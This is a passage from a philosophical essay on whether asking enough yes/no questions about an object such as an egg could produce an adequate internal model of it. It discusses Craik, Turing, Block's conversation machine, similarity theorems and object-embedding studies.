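# Could asking enough questions about an object produce an adequate internal model of it?

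## What is being asked, and what would count as an adequate model?

An internal model of an object is a representation, in a mind or a machine, whose parts and relations correspond to those of the object, so that it can be used to answer new questions about the object. A question-asking process is any procedure for learning about an object only by asking questions and recording the answers. It remains disputed whether such a process could ever produce an internal model.

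*Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) divides a hen's egg into shell, shell membrane, white, yolk and air cell (the pocket of air at the blunt end). It also lists fourteen relations that can hold between two parts of an object. Eleven describe position or containment, such as "above", "inside" and "surrounds", and the other three are "directly connected to", "requires" and "required by". The egg's five parts make twenty ordered pairs, since "the shell surrounds the yolk" and "the yolk surrounds the shell" are different claims. Asking whether each of the fourteen relations holds for each pair gives 280 yes/no questions.

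Gu and colleagues used questions of this kind to test language models, but the list also makes a good thought experiment. Suppose someone who has never come across an egg asks all 280 questions, gets correct answers and remembers them all. Does that person now have a conception of an egg?

A set of 280 questions about the layout of the egg's parts leaves out its colour, weight, smell and what happens to it in a hot pan. The dispute is about an asker who can go on to ask about every property of the egg.

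### The two positions

One side thinks that asking enough questions about an object would produce an adequate model of it. They argue that using an understanding of eggs, whether to crack one or explain one to a child, comes down to producing the right response in each situation. A long enough record of answers would contain every such response, so "real" understanding would require nothing more.

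The other side replies that the asker has only stored facts, meaning answers that can each be retrieved without the others, and that further questions just add to them. People who understand an egg have a single conception that already combines shell, white and yolk, and they draw their answers from it.

This dispute has no canonical text. It draws on psychological theories of what goes on in people's heads when they reason, philosophical arguments about whether understanding is more than knowing facts, theorems about what a learner can find out by queries, and the recent debate over whether AI systems have models of the world. Writers in these fields use "model" and "understand" in different ways, and defining the words resolves some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

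In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) give a philosophical account close to the view that asking enough questions would suffice. They propose that a set of input-output pairs fully characterises a person's or machine's understanding of an object. The set contains every relevant input one could present, paired with the response. A judge, whom they call the verifier, decides which inputs are relevant. They also point out that understanding seems to require some ability beyond knowing. It sounds odd to say that Bob "understands" his phone number, rather than "knows" it, unless he can do something more with it, such as dial it from abroad.

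This account helps the question-asker less than it first appears to. Zhang and colleagues allow any input the verifier thinks relevant, including physical objects and sounds, while a record of yes/no answers covers only one narrow sort of input. So someone can consistently hold that understanding is entirely a matter of behaviour and still deny that 280 yes/no answers, or even 280 million, amount to understanding an egg.

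### Models in the head

The idea that people carry models of things in their heads owes its modern form to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) describes prediction as a process of three steps. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will bear a train translates the bridge into words, numbers or other symbols, infers further symbols from these, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. The conclusion resembles what a full-scale trial would have shown, although the engineer has worked only with symbols and no train has crossed the bridge.

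Craik thought that some machines already worked this way, and his best example is Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of various frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. For Craik, a model is a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, and the two need to be similar only in the aspects under consideration at the time. Since a model is a different thing from its object, he expected every model to break down somewhere.

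For the hours it covers, a printed tide table gives the same heights as the machine, so a sailor may not care which one is on board. But the table is a lookup table, which stores an answer to each question and computes nothing, while the machine works out each height by combining oscillations. The sailor needs a new table when the year runs out, whereas the machine's owner can get later heights by continuing to turn the crank.

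Whether Craik would have accepted this contrast depends on how he is read. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a paper on the later psychological theory, gives a weaker reading, on which a model has the same input-output relations as the thing it simulates but need not share its structure. It notes that Kelvin's tide predictor has no structural resemblance to the earth, moon and tides. On that reading, the printed table might also count as a model, at least for the hours it covers. Craik's own wording favours the stronger reading, since he says that the predictor works in the same way as the tide in certain essential respects, and he has in mind the adding of oscillations.

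Philip Johnson-Laird, the psychologist who set out the later theory in his 1983 book *Mental Models*, explicitly required structural likeness. His models are "iconic", meaning that their parts and the relations among them correspond to those of the situation. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* describes the three levels of representation in his theory. People first encode what they hear as propositions, then build a mental model from those propositions, and the model can support a mental image.

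The middle level contributes integration, the joining of separately learned facts into one representation that supports answers none of them gives alone. Suppose the asker has learned that an egg's shell surrounds the white and that the white surrounds the yolk. Neither fact alone establishes how the shell relates to the yolk, but anyone who draws the three parts as nested rings can see, without being told, that the shell surrounds the yolk. Zhang and colleagues recount that the novelist Vladimir Nabokov tested his literature students for something similar by having them draw the layout of Dr Jekyll's house from the novel.

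A program could also reach this conclusion without drawing rings, by storing the two sentences about the egg and a rule (if x surrounds y and y surrounds z, then x surrounds z). Whether facts plus a rule count as a model is partly a question of definition. Either way, the program derives a conclusion from the facts, which is not possible with a list of facts alone.

Unlike a list of facts, an integrated model can also be more definite than the facts support. In the standard laboratory example, a person hears that A is left of B and that B is right of C. The arrangement A, C, B fits, and somebody who builds it may conclude that C is right of A. But C, A, B fits just as well, so a careful reasoner has to check for other arrangements before trusting a conclusion drawn from the first.

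### World models in AI

AI researchers use the term "world model" for this idea but don't agree on what it means. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to Craik and Johnson-Laird and warns that papers can report strong progress under one interpretation but be incomparable under another. Its core definition is that a world model predicts an environment's next state from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources.

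The 280 answers fall short by either definition, however well someone combines them, because they describe only how the egg is arranged and not what happens when it rolls off a table. A world model in the full sense is an internal model that a system uses to predict or plan, and it covers both how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes.

The same team gives the most useful account of adequacy in a longer monograph, *Physical AI* (2026). There a world model is a compact description that one can query, and its internal state has to preserve answers without having to reproduce every observation. In simplified form, the requirement is that

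p(answer | full history, actions) ≈ p(answer | compressed state, actions)

for every question in a stated set. The left side is the probability of an answer given everything observed so far and the actions about to follow. The right side is the probability the model assigns when it has only its compressed summary of that history. If the two sides match, the summary has lost nothing that these questions need.

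The monograph's example is a closed drawer, which may be free to slide or held by a latch, so the same pull can have different results. A summary for predicting whether the drawer will open can omit the surface texture, but it has to include the possibility of a latch. A summary meant for new visual questions may need much more detail. A model is therefore adequate or inadequate only relative to a set of questions, which the monograph recommends that researchers state.

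Even if a model is whatever preserves the answers, recording answers is not enough to produce one, for two reasons. The description has to be compact, and a record of every answer is not. The answers also include predictions for histories and actions that may never have occurred, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

There is also a way to say exactly what a set of questions misses. *WorldKernel* (2026) treats two possible worlds as equivalent, relative to a set of questions, when every question in the set has the same answer in both:

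ω ~ ω′ if and only if q(ω) = q(ω′) for every question q in the set.

A raw egg and a hard-boiled egg have the same parts in the same places, so questions about layout cannot distinguish them, but asking whether the white runs when the shell breaks can. *WorldKernel* applies this point to prediction. Two worlds can agree on every predictive question and still differ on what an intervention would cause or which actions are admissible, so a system that learns only to predict is not guaranteed to learn about interventions or admissible actions.

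Some proposals also deal with cases where the facts fit more than one arrangement. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in which a world model gives several possible answers to a question, with a probability for each. Such a system would not have to choose A, C, B when C, A, B fits the facts equally well.

### Three standards of adequacy

People who argue about whether a system has an adequate model of an egg may have any of three standards in mind.

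- Answering: the system gives correct answers to the questions put to it.
- Integration: its answers agree with one another and extend to unasked questions, whose answers nobody supplied and which it therefore has to work out.
- Recognition: it can recognise the thing on meeting it, or imagine it.

By the standard of answering, the claim that enough questions would be enough is close to trivial. The dispute is about the other two.

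A lookup table with the correct answers to all 280 questions meets the standard of answering perfectly. Its answers also agree with one another automatically, since true statements about one egg cannot contradict each other. But the table can't answer a question outside the list, such as the order in which a needle pushed straight through the side of the egg to the centre would meet the layers. Although the "surrounds" answers are enough to work out the order (shell, membrane, white, yolk), the table has no entry for it.

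The egg could also be turned over, so that the air cell at its blunt end moves from above the yolk to below it. Someone with an internal model can turn the model over too, and see that "above" and "below" have swapped while "surrounds" hasn't changed. Someone with only the table would have to ask the forty questions about "above" and "below" again, and nothing in the table shows which questions need repeating.

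Somebody who integrates the answers would not need all 280 questions. If x is above y, then y is below x, and the same holds for the other five pairs of opposite relations on the list. "Next to" and "directly connected to" hold in both directions. So 140 of the answers determine the other 140.

A defender of the table is always entitled to add the needle and the upturned egg to it, so the standard of integration makes a difference only where some question has gone unasked. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an asker could ever ask every question.

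A program with a diagram of the egg and rules for reasoning with it could answer the questions about the needle and the upturned egg correctly, and so meet the standard of integration for questions of this sort. It still couldn't pick out an egg placed beside a table-tennis ball and a white pebble, because its symbol for the shell connects only to its symbols for the membrane, the white and the other parts. The program lacks grounding, a connection between a symbol and what it stands for that does not go through other symbols. If "shell", "white" and "yolk" were replaced with "crust", "mantle" and "core", its reasoning about which of these surrounds which would apply equally well to the Earth.

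Zhang and colleagues make the same observation about apples. Language models usually respond properly to questions about what an apple is or what one can cook with it, but a person can also tell by drinking a cup of juice that it came from apples, or recognize the sound of someone eating one. The paper was written in 2024 about systems that took in text. A system with a microphone might well identify the sound, but it would still have trouble identifying the juice by taste.

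Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models does not require every adequate model to support recognition or imagery. *Episodes, events, and models* quotes his view that perception provides people with their richest model of the world, and if he is right, someone who learns about an object only by asking questions lacks the best source for a model of it. But according to *What are mental models?*, a summary of the theory's principal assumptions, models underlie visual images and also represent abstractions. Recognition need not be visual either, since a blind cook can recognize an egg by touch.

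A system that can picture an object may still lack the other parts of an adequate model. *Physical AI* points out that a model can render a convincing container of liquid without connecting the liquid's level to acceleration and spillage. Similarly, a program might produce a flawless film of an egg breaking and still get the order of the egg's layers wrong.

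## Why think that enough questions would be enough?

The case for thinking so has four steps.

1. Understanding a thing shows itself in the answers a person gives about it and in the actions those answers guide.
2. Someone can ask about every property of the thing.
3. Whoever has all the answers can therefore do everything that a person who understands the thing can do.
4. So whoever has all the answers is missing nothing.

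Anyone who thinks the asker still doesn't understand eggs has to name something that a person who understands them could say or do but the asker couldn't. Whatever they name, the asker could have asked how to do it. For example, the asker could have asked how to tell a fresh egg from a stale one and learned that a stale egg tends to float in water.

The first step is too weak to support the conclusion. A fever raises the reading on a thermometer, but a thermometer stuck at 39°C gives the same reading when nobody has a fever. Concluding that nothing is missing requires the stronger claim that understanding consists in the right answers and actions, as Zhang and colleagues assume when they characterise it by input-output pairs. The third step faces a different objection, since someone can know that a sharp tap on the rim of a bowl cracks an egg and still make a mess of it. A defender can reply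 that this person lacks practice rather than understanding, just as a retired surgeon whose hands shake still understands the operation.

Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), gave the best-known reason for judging minds by their answers. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to tell which is which. He thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. He also noted that examiners already use a version with only one respondent, the oral examination (viva voce), to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

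In Turing's sample examination, the candidate has compared someone to a summer's day in a sonnet. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate says the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so memorising a script wouldn't help. Turing accepted "easy contrivance" as a description of a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but he doubted that anyone would apply it to a machine that could answer questions like these.

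Turing's questions test someone who may already understand, though, whereas the person asking about eggs hopes to learn from the answers. Turing also doesn't let his interrogator demand practical demonstrations, because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. So his game bears on answers but leaves open the part of the first step that concerns action.

Suppose the asker has every answer and an onlooker still feels that something is missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008) offers a way to explain that feeling without taking it as evidence that anything is. In his example, a factory sorts "bleggs" (blue egg-shaped objects containing vanadium) from "rubes" (red cubes containing palladium), but about 2% of the blue egg-shaped objects contain palladium. Whether to call one of these a blegg depends on what one wants to know. It counts as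 a rube for choosing a bin, because the factory sorts for metal, but as a blegg for predicting whether it will glow in the dark, because it is as likely to glow as any other blue egg-shaped object. "Is it a blegg?" therefore stands in for some other question, and once an observer has checked the object's colour, shape, texture, glow and contents, there is no other question left for it to stand in for.

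People still feel an urge to ask whether the object is really a blegg, and Yudkowsky traces this urge to the way brains may handle categories. He compares two networks. In Network 1, every unit corresponds to an observable property, and the units connect directly to one another. In Network 2, the observable properties connect to a central unit for "blegg". Once an observer knows every observable property, no unit in Network 1 can vary, but the central unit in Network 2 still can. He suggests that this feels like an unanswered question to someone whose brain works like Network 2. People who know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass have the same feeling when they wonder whether it is a planet.

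Yudkowsky is writing about category membership, but his diagnosis could also apply to the question "But does the asker really understand eggs?", which likewise seems to survive every test anyone could run. However, his comparison of the networks gives a reason for caution. If Network 1 connects every pair of properties, it needs ten connections for five properties and 4,950 for a hundred, while Network 2 needs only one per property. He thinks Network 2 is closer to the human brain because it is fast, scalable and uses few resources. Its central unit is unnecessary only when the observer already knows every property. Until then, an observer who has seen only that an object is blue and furred can use the unit to guess whether it contains vanadium. So *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* supports the claim that a person with every answer would need no further conception of the thing, but it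 gives no reason to think that anyone could manage without one while answers are still missing.

### Answers fitted by a model

Turing warned against assuming that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He called this a fallacy that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, and he thought it made the work of drawing out consequences look worthless. The argument that enough questions would be enough is stronger if we accept this warning. In this version, the asker looks for a model that fits the answers, rather than just storing them, and uses it to answer questions that weren't asked.

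An example Turing used to explain digital computers shows how much smaller a model can be than a lookup table. A wheel has three positions and clicks round to the next one every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. Six facts specify where the wheel goes from each position with the lever on or off, and three more specify whether the lamp is on in each position. Given the starting position, these nine facts determine whether the lamp will be on after any sequence of lever settings. A lookup table would need an entry for every sequence, and a single minute allows 2⁶⁰ of them, more than a quintillion.

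Nobody can write down a few facts that generate everything there is to know about eggs, so for ordinary objects, the evidence that a model can extend a limited set of answers comes from psychology. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,854 kinds of object using answers to one simple question. Online workers saw unlabelled photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. Shown a tomato, milk and a table, a worker might pair the tomato with the milk because both are food. With lipstick and a rock instead, the worker might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

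The researchers used these choices to build an embedding, which represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects are close together.

1. Give each object a list of 90 numbers, none below zero, one for each dimension of the space. Nobody decides in advance what the dimensions mean.
2. Calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding up the products: S(i, j) = Σ xᵢ𝒻 · xⱼ𝒻, where f runs over the dimensions.
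3. Turn the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that people pair i with j, when the third object is k, is exp S(i, j) divided by the sum exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k).
4. Adjust all the numbers, over many passes through the data, to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that grows with the size of the numbers. The penalty pushes most of them towards zero and leaves some dimensions nearly empty, and the researchers discard those.

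For example, suppose one dimension stands for food and another for redness, and a tomato scores 2 and 1 on them, milk 2 and 0, and lipstick 0 and 2. The similarities are then 4 for tomato and milk, 2 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. Step 3 turns these into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If most workers paired the tomato with the lipstick, step 4 would raise the scores for redness or lower those for food.

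After fitting, 49 dimensions remained, and the median object scored above zero on only 14 of them. Many were easy to interpret. One was high for animals, others for things made of metal or wood, and another for red things. Zheng and colleagues used 1,450,119 judgments, about 0.14% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets (they report roughly 0.13%). The embedding's 90,846 numbers yield a prediction for every possible triplet.

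The predictions remained accurate on triplets that were not used to fit the embedding. The researchers showed each of 1,000 new triplets to 25 workers and kept the 614 with at least 20 reliable responses. People disagree about which object is the odd one out, so even a perfect predictor would match individual choices only 67.3% of the time. The embedding matched 63.7% of choices. Guessing would match 33.3%, and the best of the comparison models, which used word statistics from large bodies of text, matched 49.3%.

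A harder test used 48 objects, each from a different category. Zheng and colleagues refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of the 48, so it had no direct information about how they compared with one another. It still predicted 59.2% of choices among them, and its predicted similarities correlated with the observed ones at 0.90. The embedding also helped answer quite different questions. Assigning each object the category of its nearest neighbour in the embedding gave the right answer out of 23 categories 84.6% of the time. The embedding was less good at predicting how typical an object is of its category, with a median correlation of 0.55 across nine categories and no reliable relationship for animals.

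Asking only some of the possible questions works here because properties tend to occur together. If they were all independent, knowing nineteen of an object's properties would not help predict the twentieth, and the asker would have to ask about each one. In Yudkowsky's factory, by contrast, someone who knows that an object is blue and egg-shaped can correctly predict which metal it contains about 98% of the time. Things with feathers usually have wings and things made of metal are usually hard, so one answer makes many others probable. But a model built on such regularities will sometimes be wrong about a particular object, such as an egg that has been boiled.

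*VICE*, a later paper from some of the same researchers (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), derives a bound on how many judgments are needed before an embedding that fits them will almost certainly do nearly as well on new ones. The bound is proportional to the number of objects times the number of dimensions. If the number of dimensions stays the same, doubling the objects roughly doubles the judgments needed but multiplies the possible triplets by eight. For 1,854 objects, 49 dimensions and a tolerance of ten percentage points, settings like theirs give about 8.8 million judgments, less than 1% of the triplets. The bound is conservative, and Zheng and colleagues did well with about a sixth of that number.

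This is good evidence that fitted answers extend to unasked questions, but two features of the experiment limit what it implies about eggs. First, the workers already understood the objects in the photographs, so the embedding is a model of how people compare things, and any integration behind their choices happened in their heads. The embedding leaves out most of what they know, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An egg's position in 49 dimensions can predict that people will group it with other food, but it doesn't represent the fact that the shell surrounds the yolk. Second, the answers don't determine a single model. Eleven further fits from different random starting points produced between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average only about 39 dimensions in one fit had a close counterpart in another.

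### Can anyone ask about every property?

The second step of the argument assumes that the questions could end. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), described a sense in which a complete set of answers exists. He held that every individual substance has a concept so complete that everything true of the substance follows from it. God could tell from Alexander the Great's concept that Alexander would defeat Darius and whether he would die naturally or by poison, facts that people can learn only from history.

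Leibniz might not have counted an egg as an individual substance, and even if he had, his idea only partly helps the question-asker. A thing's complete concept includes its relations to everything else in the universe, so the asker would have to find out about the hen, the carton and the moon as well. Leibniz also thought that a finite mind could never finish the analysis. And in his account the answers follow from the complete concept, whereas the asker hopes to work from the answers to the concept.

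Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, described a similar limit in perception. In *Ideas* (1913) he argued that a physical thing only ever appears from one side at a time. Turning an egg to see the back hides the front, and you can always look at it from another distance or angle, or in another light, so no finite series of views is complete. People still see an egg and not just the front of one, because the view brings expectations about the sides they can't see, and they would be surprised to pick it up and find an empty half-shell.

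Husserl's point suggests that no one can finish asking questions about an object. It is also a reason not to require the asker to finish, since people understand eggs without having seen every side of one. They have good expectations about what they would see next, and a model fitted to answers might supply those too.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that real things, unlike fictional ones, have inexhaustible detail. Humpty Dumpty has no weight unless an author gives him one, while a real egg always has further properties that nobody has described. Some of this detail is not a problem, because a single measurement can settle endlessly many questions. If an egg weighs 60 grams, we know it is lighter than 61 grams, lighter than 62 grams, and so on. The more serious problem is that new concepts bring new kinds of question. Nobody in Leibniz's time could have asked whether egg white contains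 lysozyme, an enzyme that Alexander Fleming described in 1922.

Even questions that people could ask often don't occur to them. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier studies in which volunteers listed the properties of hundreds of objects. One study collected 5,929 properties for 638 objects. Few people would think to mention that one can throw a tomato unless they had a particular situation in mind. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that someone may report that an animal "is found in Florida" and forget to say that it is an animal.

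People may not know which properties they rely on to recognize an object. Robin Hill, writing for *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, points out that we would describe a dog by its wet nose, ears and fur, though we may recognize it by its gait or the tilt of its head. Someone who based their questions on our description could then get correct answers but miss the properties we use. Odd-one-out judgments partly avoid this problem, because people can respond to a similarity without naming it.

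The best reply to these objections is that the argument doesn't require a model to capture every property of an object. A model only has to be adequate for some purpose, and *Physical AI* ties adequacy to a stated set of questions. A cook, for example, doesn't need to know how far an egg is from the moon. Human understanding is limited in the same way. Turing noted that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The exact pattern of cracks in a dropped egg may also depend on details too fine for anyone to ask about, but we wouldn't conclude that someone who can't predict the pattern doesn't understand eggs.

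I think this reply saves the argument at the cost of changing it.

The second step is now "someone can ask about every property that matters", so someone has to decide which properties matter before the questions can stop.

### Picking out an egg in twenty questions

The parlour game Twenty Questions seems to show that very few questions are enough. One player thinks of an object, and the others try to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so twenty answers can single out one item from 1,048,576 (2²⁰). That is far more kinds of object than most people could name.

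This works because each item can have its own number from 0 to 1,048,575, written in binary as a string of twenty ones and zeros. The first question is whether the first digit is a 1, the second is whether the second digit is a 1, and so on. After twenty answers, the asker knows the whole number, and therefore which item it is.

The asker may still know nothing about the item except its number. If the item is an egg, none of the twenty answers concerned a shell or a yolk. To get a description from the number, the asker needs a catalogue that already contains that description. Suppose the catalogue has the answers to 280 questions about each item, as many as Gu and colleagues' method gives for an egg. It then holds 293,601,280 answers, and the twenty questions only identify which 280 of them to read.

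Real players ask more informative questions than this. Hill mentions "Is it bigger than a breadbox?", a common second question that is often more useful than it sounds. The answer does describe the object a little. But players who guess "an egg" after a dozen questions know about the yolk because they knew about eggs before the game began. Someone who had never come across an egg could hear the same answers and have nothing to guess. Identifying an object takes few questions because the players already know the candidates, and someone trying to build a model from nothing can't rely on so few.

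### Why some questions must count for more

We cannot avoid choosing between questions by asking all of them and giving every answer equal weight. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that categories such as "egg" would not emerge from counting the answers that things share. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are just as similar as two swans.

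There are 16 possible predicates for a set of four objects, such as two hen's eggs, a table-tennis ball and a pebble, if we count predicates true of exactly the same objects as one. Each predicate is either true or false of each object, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities, including one true of all four objects and one true of none. Any two of the objects share 4 predicates, because a predicate true of both can still be true or false of each of the other two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

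| Predicates shared by the two eggs | Predicates shared by the first egg and the pebble |
|---|---|
| True of the two eggs only | True of the first egg and the pebble only |
| True of the two eggs and the ball | True of the first egg, the pebble and the second egg |
| True of the two eggs and the pebble | True of the first egg, the pebble and the ball |
| True of all four | True of all four |

For any pair, four predicates are also true of the first object but not the second, four are true of the second but not the first, and four are true of neither. If resemblance is the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one object, every pair scores 4/12, or one third. The same holds for larger collections. With n distinguishable objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates.

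The natural objection is that "is the first egg or the pebble" isn't a real property, so it shouldn't count. Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines several attempts to count only real properties and finds it surprisingly hard to do by rule. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties formed with "and", as long as something has them, but rejected those formed with "or" or "not".

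Following an argument by John Bacon, Blumson shows that these rules leave each thing with only one property. If an egg is white and oval, then being both white and oval is a property too. But "white" is logically equivalent to "white, or both white and oval", which joins two properties with "or". The rules allow this only if being white and being both white and oval are the same property. The same reasoning applies to "oval", so white and oval would have to be one property. As a result, every pair of different things has a resemblance of zero instead of one third.

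Blumson's own solution keeps all the predicates but weights them differently. Suppose that the predicate true of only the two eggs, which we would call "is an egg", has a weight of 10 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The two eggs then score 13/21, or about 0.62, while the first egg and the pebble score 4/21, or about 0.19. The eggs are now more alike than the egg and the pebble, but only because of a weight that doesn't come from the sixteen predicates.

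Unasked questions raise the same difficulty. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats Watanabe's theorem as one case of a general kind of relativity, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" emerald as another. Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the answers collected so far fit both words, but the words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds that nobody examines until after the date. An asker who expects those later emeralds to be green is giving "green" more weight than "grue".

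So the argument for sufficiency also needs a way to weight the answers, and philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Blumson contrasts Goodman, who thinks weights reflect what matters to us, with David Lewis, who thinks some properties are objectively more natural than others. If Lewis is right, an asker might hope to discover the weights by noticing which answers help to predict others, as an object's colour predicts its metal in the blegg factory. On Goodman's view, the asker also has to know what the answers will be used for. Zheng and colleagues didn't have to settle this, because their workers' choices already reflected a sense of which similarities mattered, and the fitting turned that sense into numbers.

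## Why might a full set of answers still not be a concept?

Someone who denies that the asker has a concept of an egg may be making either of two objections. The first is that the asker kept the answers as separate items and could have made something better out of them. The second is that nobody could get a concept from answers alone, whatever they did with them. These objections are easy to confuse, but showing that the asker stored the answers badly doesn't show that asking questions can't work.

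### Answers that describe an impossible egg

Twenty of the yes-or-no questions about an egg are about whether one part is above another, with one question for each ordered pair of parts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to answer them all. A notebook with twenty lines could hold any of these sets of answers, but most describe impossible arrangements, such as the shell above the white, the white above the yolk and the yolk above the shell.

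Two rules exclude the impossible patterns. If x is above y, then y is not above x (asymmetry). If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z (transitivity). A relation that satisfies both rules is a strict partial order. Entry *A001035* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) counts 4,231 such orders on five labelled items, so the rules leave about one pattern in 248.

The counting is easier to follow with three parts, which have six questions and 64 patterns. Nineteen of the 64 obey the rules:

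- one in which no part is above any other
- six with a single "yes"
- three in which one part is above both of the others, and those two are not above each other
- three in which two parts are above the third, and those two are not above each other
- six in which the parts form a stack.

How many patterns are possible depends on what you know about "above". If every part has a definite height and "above" means "higher than", a part can't be level with two others that are at different heights. With three parts, that excludes the six patterns with a single "yes" and leaves 13. With five parts, it leaves 541. Someone who represents the five parts as labelled blocks on shelves can only produce one of these 541 patterns, even without knowing any rules, because no arrangement of the blocks can break them.

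This difference matters only when an answer is missing, wrong or out of date, since a real egg never breaks the rules and complete, true answers about it won't either. Suppose five blocks stand in a single stack and the asker copies down one of the twenty answers wrongly. Using the two rules, the asker can detect sixteen of the twenty possible mistakes. The other four, writing "no" where a block is directly above its neighbour, go unnoticed because the two blocks could have been level.

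Rules can be added to the list, but something still has to apply them to the other entries. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a third premise, that the first two lead to it. Then the Tortoise asks for a fourth premise, that the first three lead to it, and so on forever. Similarly, an asker who writes "'above' is transitive" on line 21 of a notebook just has twenty-one separate entries. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, for example, used software to apply hand-written rules to hand-written facts.

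Once something applies the rules, changing one answer can force changes to others, and it would be odd to still call the result a list. But the asker could have learned both rules by asking whether they hold. So the argument from structure is only about how the answers are stored, and someone who thinks questions are enough can accept all of it.

### A machine with every conversation on tape

Turing expected follow-up questions to expose a candidate who had only memorised answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that stores a reply to every possible follow-up.

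1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour.
2. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string.
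4. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

If the programmers have done their job, the machine will reply sensibly about spring days, winter days and Christmas, in whatever order the examiner raises them. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", using "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all. If the machine makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of it deserves the credit. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

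But Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come about by cosmic accident, without drawing on anyone's cleverness, because all it does is search and copy. If he is right, understanding takes more than giving the right answers, which contradicts the strong version of the argument for sufficiency.

The usual objection is that the machine is too big to exist. If an interrogator asks 100 questions in a row and picks each from a menu of 1,000, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the machine needs an entry for each one. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block gets an even larger figure, 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, by supposing, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. He points out that the machine could save space by storing its conversations as a tree, with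 one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, only those 50 create new branches, but that still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right for a claim of that kind. A definition of "triangle" that admitted a four-sided figure would be wrong even if the figure were too large to draw. But a machine that nobody could build is no objection to the weaker claim that real askers with enough answers understand eggs.

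The objection that a table of answers would be too large doesn't apply to fixed facts about an egg. A table for conversation grows so quickly because the right reply to "Why?" or "What about the other one?" depends on what was said earlier, whereas the shell surrounds the yolk whatever anyone asked before. A table for 1,000 questions about fixed facts needs only 1,000 entries, and one for the 280 questions about the egg's layout would fit in a school exercise book. So nobody can defend an asker with a table of fixed facts by saying that such a table couldn't exist. The table grows quickly again, as with the lever settings of Turing's wheel, when the questions are about an egg that somebody has chilled, then boiled, then dropped.

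Any real system has to work out its answers to questions like these. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids it. Block answered that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the system. He also objected that if the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a trimmed version of his machine might qualify as intelligent. But if the method has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, because our own methods may also become unmanageable on long enough tasks.

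Whichever side of that exchange is right, the example of the machine is an objection only to storing answers. Its programmers wrote down every reply in advance, but an asker could use answers to find a method for answering.

### Compression can find the wrong pattern

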